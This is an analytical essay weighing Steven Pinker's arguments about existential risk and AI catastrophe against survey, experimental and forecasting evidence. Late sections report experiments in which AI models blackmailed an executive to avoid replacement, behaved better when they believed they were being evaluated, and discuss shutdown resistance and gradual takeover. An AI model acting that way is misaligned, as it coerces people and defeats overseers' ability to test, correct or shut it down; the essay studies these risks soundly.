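Pinker writes that "humanity has a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He thinks availability bias may lead people to worry no more about nuclear war than about an equally vivid robot uprising. Other critics make the same complaint in the AI debate. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

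In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

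The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms such as bias and misinformation also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, whereas they should have fallen if worry were a fixed quantity. The smaller increase was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

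The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the same measure rose by 0.11 points, which was also not statistically significant.

These experiments count against the idea that worry about one danger automatically reduces worry about another. They are weaker evidence against Pinker's claim, because he fears that exotic risks will distract people from climate change and nuclear war, while Hoes and Gilardi looked at distraction from other harms from AI. Seeing five headlines is also different from following years of alarming news, and the rating scales let participants give every danger a high score.

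The pandemic came closer to a real competition between dangers. Matthew Sisco, Elke Weber and colleagues reported in 2023 that as COVID-19 took over, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. So Pinker may be right that one danger draws attention away from another, but wrong that it reduces anxiety about the other. Attention still matters, because the more time a government spends on AI at a summit, the less it has there for nuclear weapons.

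Money is finite, but the amounts at issue are small. Torres says that existential-risk studies had produced fewer publications than research on dung beetles, so abolishing the field would have freed almost nothing for other causes. Spending $10 billion a year on AI safety would equal about half a percent of the more than $2 trillion the world now invests in clean energy each year. Freitas-Groff's more basic objection is that the argument begs the question. Money spent on AI risk is wasted if the risk is negligible and may be well spent if it isn't, so a finite budget is a reason to find out how large the risk is.

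### The survey behind the fatalism argument

Pinker calls fatalism "the greatest danger of all" because people who believe humanity is finished have no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments to change their nuclear policies. In McCabe (2018), *It's not as bad as you think*, he adds that radicalism is also a danger, because people who think their institutions are beyond repair may listen to demagogues who want to burn everything down.

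In the 2018 essay, Pinker's evidence for fatalism is a 2013 survey. He reports that most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that, because the future looks grim, people have to put themselves and their loved ones first.

Randle and Eckersley published the full results in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015). They surveyed 2,073 adults online in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, with quotas for age, sex and region. Of these, 54 percent put the chance that "our existing way of life will end" in the next 100 years at 50 percent or higher, and 24 percent put the chance that humans would be wiped out that high. Respondents also gave their opinion of six statements, and could agree with as many as they liked. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each.

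| Statement (paraphrased) | Everyone | End of way of life: under 50% | End of way of life: 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The future is grim, so look after ourselves and loved ones | 48 | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 34 | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 36 | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |
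| Return to traditional religious teachings | 35 | 31 | 39 | 31 | 47 |
| Transform our worldview and way of life | 78 | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Hope rests with a global movement for a better world | 68 | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

Pinker reports the 52 percent correctly but leaves out that 42 percent of the less pessimistic respondents also agreed, and that 79 percent of the pessimists wanted to transform our way of life to create a better future. Since 52 and 79 add up to 131, at least 31 percent of the pessimists must have agreed with both statements. The pessimists were slightly less likely than the others to accept the advice to enjoy life and not worry, which is the statement closest to Pinker's "Eat, drink and be merry".

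The answers about extinction fit Pinker's claim better. People who thought extinction at least 50 percent likely were 16 points more likely than others to favor looking after their own, and 6 points more likely to favor enjoying life now. But they supported transforming our way of life about as much as everyone else.

These answers don't show what the respondents would do. Anyone who thinks the future is grim already agrees with half of the first statement, and people can say that the world must change without doing anything to change it. Randle and Eckersley share some of Pinker's concern, warning that a loss of hope can drive people to rely on their own resources. But their data cast more doubt on the idea of a finite budget of anxiety, because people who worried more about world problems also tended to worry more about their personal lives (correlation 0.49).

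### Whether fear makes people act

In the second part of *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres argues that fear can be a great motivator. Pinker cites the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's suggestion that "collapse anxiety" stops Americans from enjoying their prosperity, but Torres could find no data supporting it. Torres also disputes Pinker's claim that few writers on technological risk think about the psychological effects of their warnings. Bostrom, for example, wrote in one of the field's founding papers that the point was not to wallow in gloom.

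Torres argues that fear motivates people, citing personal experience and the example of David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. But a sample of people who work on existential risk leaves out anyone who despaired and quit.

Larger studies since then have had mixed results. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 American adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near were more willing to support extreme action against global risks such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI, while those who expected a divine power to bring the end were less willing.

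That is poor evidence for fatalism, at least among people who don't expect God to end the world. But the "extreme action" in the survey included martial law, so the result also lends some support to Pinker's worries about overreaction and radicalism. The result is also only a correlation. Billet himself says in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change.

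Experiments on climate messages are better at separating cause from correlation. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any other intervention did. But no intervention got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several got them to do less. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports some evidence that a "doom and gloom" message increased people's motivation to exert effort.

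Observational studies of climate attitudes mostly find that worry and action are correlated. In *Climate change boredom*, people who worried more had stronger intentions to act (a standardized coefficient of 0.41), while those bored with the subject had weaker ones (−0.12). *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* reports that activists and volunteers began with more climate distress, and that distress rose over six months even as hope and wellbeing improved. By contrast, *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* found that people who saw doom headlines as more manipulative had lower intentions to act (a coefficient of −0.13). The researchers suspect that doom messages weaken people's resolve, but people who care less about the climate may be quicker to suspect manipulation.

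There is less evidence on warnings about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. That would make the warnings ineffective, but it wouldn't mean that they make people despair. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares cowrote. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent, and the share who wanted to make the risk a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent. Attendees had chosen to come and there was no control group, but they showed no sign of giving up.

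Whether predicting doom does harm probably depends largely on whether people think their efforts would help. As *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* notes, concerned people may still do nothing because they believe their actions do not matter. A forecast can be frightening without encouraging that belief. Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century unless it changed course. Torres compares this to a doctor telling a patient to change habits or risk dying, whereas "Humanity is screwed" suggests no action that could help.

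### How a true warning could weaken prevention

Fatalism can also have a rational basis. In the economic model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people care less about future benefits if they may not survive to enjoy them. Acknowledging a higher extinction risk therefore makes them less inclined to invest in preventing catastrophes, which makes extinction even more likely. This is the strongest theoretical support for Pinker's claim, and it applies even if a warning of doom is accurate.

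A higher risk also gives people more to gain from reducing it, however. A simplified calculation shows how the two effects compete. Suppose people receive a constant benefit v each year, discount the future at a rate d out of ordinary impatience, and face a yearly extinction risk h. Their whole future is worth v/(d + h), and permanently reducing the risk by a small fraction f is worth about

f × v × h/(d + h)^2

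This value rises with h until h equals d, and then falls. If d is 1 percent, the turning point is an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, or about 63 percent over a century. Below that level, a warning that raises people's estimates gives them more reason to invest in prevention. If d is only 0.1 percent, the turning point is about 10 percent over a century. So a warning could lead a rational person to invest either more or less in prevention, depending on how high the risk is and how patient the person is.

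### Weighing a warning against its harms

Even if all the harms Pinker describes are real, someone deciding whether to sound an alarm has to compare them with the harm it might prevent. For example, suppose an alarm leads to a precaution that removes a tenth of a 1 percent risk of killing 8 billion people. That saves 8 million expected lives (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1). If the alarm also adds a 0.1 percent chance of a war that kills 1 billion people, the expected loss is 1 million lives, so on these illustrative figures the alarm is worth raising.

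The two sides balance when the original risk is 0.125 percent. If it is 0.01 percent, roughly the natural extinction risk over a century, the precaution saves only 80,000 expected lives and the alarm still costs 1 million. The break-even point also moves with the other assumptions:

| Share of the risk removed | Added chance of the war | Break-even risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.125% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.25% |
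| 1% | 1% | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | None (above 100%) |

In the last row, the precaution does so little and the alarm is so dangerous that staying quiet is better whatever the risk. In the other rows, the answer depends on an estimate of the risk, and Pinker distrusts such estimates. The alarm would be justified in the first row but not the second if the risk were 0.38 percent, the median superforecaster's estimate for extinction from AI by 2100. It would be justified in both at the median AI expert's estimate of 3 percent. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Ten percent is 80 times the break-even point in the first row.

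The chance that a warning will start a war is just as hard to measure, so Pinker's argument depends on two uncertain probabilities. Governments can sometimes avoid the risk of a warning starting a war by taking precautions without causing much alarm, as when they paid astronomers to search for dangerous asteroids. This is harder when a precaution would cost powerful industries a lot of money, because politicians may not impose it until voters are worried.

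## How the outlook shapes Pinker's dismissal of AI catastrophe

Pinker doesn't want voters to worry that AI will wipe out humanity, because he thinks this fear rests on mistakes about intelligence and about engineers. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he answers two versions of it. In one, a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) decides to take over. Pinker replies that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. Humans like to dominate their rivals because natural selection made them that way, he argues, but a designed machine need not have that urge.

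In the other version, AI does harm by following orders too literally. Someone tells it to make paper clips, and it turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require humans who are clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but can't work out what its makers meant.

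Pinker also argues that intelligence is "a contraption of gadgets" for solving particular problems, and that each gadget needs knowledge that comes only from dealing with the world. Even an AI that wanted power, he says, would need human cooperation. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who says that an AI could design a faster processor in an instant but would then have to wait for a factory to make it.

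### What depends on the outlook

The truth of Pinker's claims about goals and gadgets doesn't depend on whether human life has improved over the past two centuries. He also held them before he wrote *Enlightenment Now*. He made the point about goals in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), and *How the Mind Works* (1997) described the mind as a set of specialized modules.

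Pinker's comparison of AI with Y2K depends on his outlook, since it persuades only people who already suspect another false alarm. His confidence that builders will test an AI before trusting it also depends on that outlook, because it is a claim about people and institutions. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in a 2019 book on AI, argues that prophets of technological disaster underestimate norms and laws. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Pinker's graduate class not to work on speech recognition, saying its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker says that rich democracies could since have put monitored cameras in every bar and bedroom, but that their citizens wouldn't stand for it.

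This is decent evidence about how democracies treat a technology that governments might abuse, but weaker evidence about accidents. A surveillance state needs officials who want one and can keep it going, while one developer's mistake might be enough to produce a disastrous AI.

### Critics who share Pinker's faith in progress

Torres thinks Pinker's outlook led him to misread his opponents. Pinker describes pessimists who have to concede that life is improving and then fall back on predictions of catastrophe. But many people who worry about AI are enthusiastic about technology. Bostrom wrote a "Letter from Utopia" about the blissful lives our descendants could lead. He did call doom the "default outcome" of superintelligence, but Torres takes this to mean the outcome if nobody solves the problem of controlling it. On that reading, Bostrom is treating AI as a problem to solve, as Pinker recommends,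 and Pinker is attacking a straw man.

Freitas-Groff made a similar point in 2018 in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* He describes AI safety researchers as people who expect AI to bring great benefits and want to reduce a small chance of ruining those benefits. The previous summer, he had suggested that they publicize the danger more, and they objected strongly because they thought hyperbole could do harm.

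That description fits the field less well in 2026, when Alexander puts the odds of extinction as high as one in three. Pinker's complaint about alarm describes his opponents more accurately now than when he first made it. But the alarm has grown partly because AI has advanced, so its growth doesn't make him more likely to be right about the danger.

### Goals without a lust for power

People who worry about AI catastrophe agree with Pinker that intelligence is separate from goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis and draws the opposite conclusion from it, that if a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, nobody can assume its goal will suit humans. Researchers add a second idea, instrumental convergence, which is that a system will usually do better at whatever it is trying to do if it keeps running, has more resources and stops people from changing its goal. Stuart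 Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if someone has switched it off. The robot could therefore resist being switched off without any desire for power, as long as it had a task and could foresee what would interrupt it.

Pinker argues that a truly intelligent system would balance conflicting goals and understand what people meant by an order. In his 2018 review, Aaronson finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of Pinker's argument. If goals are separate from intelligence, an AI could understand human wishes perfectly without sharing them. Humans already use great intelligence to pursue ends that others find base or bizarre.

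The literal-minded paper-clip machine looks dated, because current language models are good at working out what a user means, though they may not always do it. Pinker observed in 2018 that no program had yet "made a move toward taking over the lab". In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. Models from every developer sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an executive, when that was the way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goal.

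Anthropic had set up the scenarios so that the models had few other options, which makes the results a poor guide to ordinary use. They still count against Pinker's view that designed minds are harmless unless someone builds in a drive to dominate, because nobody had built the models to blackmail. One plausible explanation is that the models learned from human writing and may have picked up some of the motives Pinker traces to natural selection.

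### One doubtful assumption after another

Pinker made a more general complaint in a 2023 email discussion with the writer Richard Hanania, which Hanania published. Pinker said that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another" until they are far beyond experience, and that each step "exponentiates our ignorance". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reprinted part of the discussion with the comment that Pinker was harsh but not far from the blogger's own view.

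If a catastrophe requires five independent steps and each is 80 percent likely, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Someone who finds every step convincing should therefore still expect the catastrophe not to happen. A small error in the estimate for each step also produces a larger error in the result. At 90 percent per step, the chance of all five is 59 percent, and at 70 percent it is 17 percent.

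But multiplying the chances is misleading if the steps are connected. Suppose each step has an 80 percent chance, and all five happen or fail together because they depend on the same fact. The chance of all five is then 80 percent. Yudkowsky calls ignoring this the "multiple-stage fallacy", and the standard example comes from the forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself refute a 2 percent forecast. But the stages were plainly related, since whatever got Trump through the early ones was likely to help him in the later ones.

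A forecaster can avoid the problem by asking how likely each step is if the earlier ones have already happened. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 with six steps, from the feasibility of building advanced AI agents to a permanent loss of human control. He multiplied the probabilities and got about 5 percent by 2070, a figure he later raised to more than 10 percent. Pinker could dispute any of the six probabilities, but not on the grounds that Carlsmith failed to multiply them.

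There may also be several routes to the same disaster. Three independent routes with a 5 percent chance each would give a total chance of about 14 percent. Real routes overlap because most require a very capable AI, so the total would probably be lower.

Even the unadjusted figure, a 33 percent chance of extinction, does little to support Pinker's case, because it is as high as Alexander's upper estimate. To get below 1 percent with five steps, Pinker would need to show that a typical step is less than 40 percent likely, so the number of steps can't replace arguments about particular ones.

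### Pinker's expectations of AI

Alexander thinks Pinker has been wrong in particular about how capable AI will become. In his October 2026 letter, he accuses Pinker of finding it implausible, at each stage, that AI would get smarter than it already was, and gives examples from 2019, 2022 and 2023.

Pinker wrote in a 2019 chapter that AI systems were "nowhere near achieving general intelligence" and worked only on problems that need no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning". In 2022 he joined a debate on Aaronson's blog about whether larger language models would stop making the blunders of smaller ones, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander thought they would. Pinker answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought language models were crippled by having no model of the world. In 2023, GPT-4 was able to add the trophies correctly.

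In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker said he had asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon, and it replied that nobody had specified this. He called artificial general intelligence an incoherent idea, like a "general machine". When the interviewer asked about exponential improvement, he said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve." Two years later METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found exponential improvement on one measure, as the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

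By late 2026, AI could do far more than Pinker's descriptions suggested. Few tasks demand more abstract, stepwise reasoning than proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, yet Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved it. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

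Alexander overstates the charge. Pinker wrote in 2018 that programs would "surely get better", and in 2022 he predicted "better and better gadgets". But he badly underestimated the speed and breadth of progress, and in 2022 he admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a system could do. He also knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence in 2018, although OpenAI and DeepMind had both announced that aim.

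### Testing before handing over control

If AI is going to be far more capable than Pinker expected, his premise that builders will check it first matters more. Aaronson objects that humans invented nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. A dangerous AI would be harder to contain than a bomb because people could copy its code. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" is "Don't build one", which works only if every capable developer follows it and can recognize such a machine in advance.

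METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

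The review supports part of what Pinker says. Anthropic tested its models, published its reasoning and let outsiders criticize it, much as he would expect of engineers. But a test is useful only if it can find the fault, and models can behave better when they recognize a test. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was being evaluated. Safety that depends on limited capability is also temporary, since developers are working hard to remove the limits.

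Pinker's dilemma about brilliant designers and moronic managers doesn't cover the case where people give an AI control gradually. A company might let an AI write code, then approve the code, then run the computers, with each step looking reasonable after the last one went well.

### AI safety and AI doom

Pinker's position in 2026 is softer in some respects. The 2018 essay treats the robot uprising as a myth and names only one real challenge from AI, job losses to automation. *Quillette* ran his September 2026 letter under a line that begins "The dangers of AI are real", and the subtitle of his November essay is about "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". In the parody by Robbins, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. The parody also mentions a list of safeguards from Pinker, which apparently includes making companies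 pay for harm.

In the September letter, Pinker stands by his view on extinction, that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the paper-clip machine. He also repeats that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that a later model will be more intelligent than humans in the same sense. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason why it would do so just short of the human level.

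Alexander also points out that abilities go together. Psychologists find a general factor, called *g*, behind people's scores on different mental tests, and biologists have found something like it in other animals. AI models that translate well also tend to write better sonnets. Pinker addressed the human evidence in 2022, when he compared *g* to horsepower, a meaningful measure that doesn't explain how a car moves. That is fair as psychology, but a collection of gadgets that could outdo people at programming, persuasion and biology would be dangerous even if no single faculty lay behind those abilities.

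Pinker's view that an AI can be strong in one ability and weak in another has some recent support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judges that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is highly intelligent but in many ways a step back in usefulness. He also warns that anyone with a fixed list of what AI will do is reasoning from a bad premise. Pinker's point about experiments has held up better than his forecasts. Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, so the Riemann result shows little about how quickly AI could master a subject where it has to wait for cells to grow.

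It is easier to separate concern for safety from fear of doom in people's opinions than in their work. Testing whether a model hides its intentions is ordinary safety engineering, but someone who feared a takeover would do it too. Many experts also have both concerns. Pinker wrote in 2018 that most AI experts weren't worried, but many of the researchers in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites feared extinction, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

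### Explaining Pinker's belief

Pinker's critics attribute his dismissal of AI catastrophe to his outlook, but they object when he explains their views in a similar way. Alexander complained that Pinker had told the public that people fear AI only because they are male. Pinker denied making personal attacks and said he had mainly offered arguments. In his 2015 piece for Edge, he did call it "telling" that techno-prophets rarely imagine AI developing "along female lines", with no desire to dominate. This was a remark about his opponents' psychology, but he also made an argument about goals, which they could answer. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* applies the same kind of explanation to people who predict catastrophe, but such explanations don't answer either side's arguments.

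Pinker's faith in progress doesn't explain his views on AI very well. Aaronson shares nearly all of Pinker's values and admires the same progress, but thinks Pinker's arguments about AI fail. Hanania came to doubt AI doom through a different argument, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If faith in progress had decided Pinker's views, he should have expected too much of AI, but he expected too little. His theory of intelligence as a set of specialized gadgets explains that mistake much better than his optimism does.

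The outlook probably explains Pinker's Y2K comparison and his trust in the people who build AI, which the METR review gives good reason to doubt. His claim that intelligence brings no desire for power is correct as far as it goes, but it doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence. His point that AI would need experiments, factories and electricity is stronger. That need makes a sudden takeover less likely, but not a gradual one in which people build the factories and put AI in charge because it runs them well.
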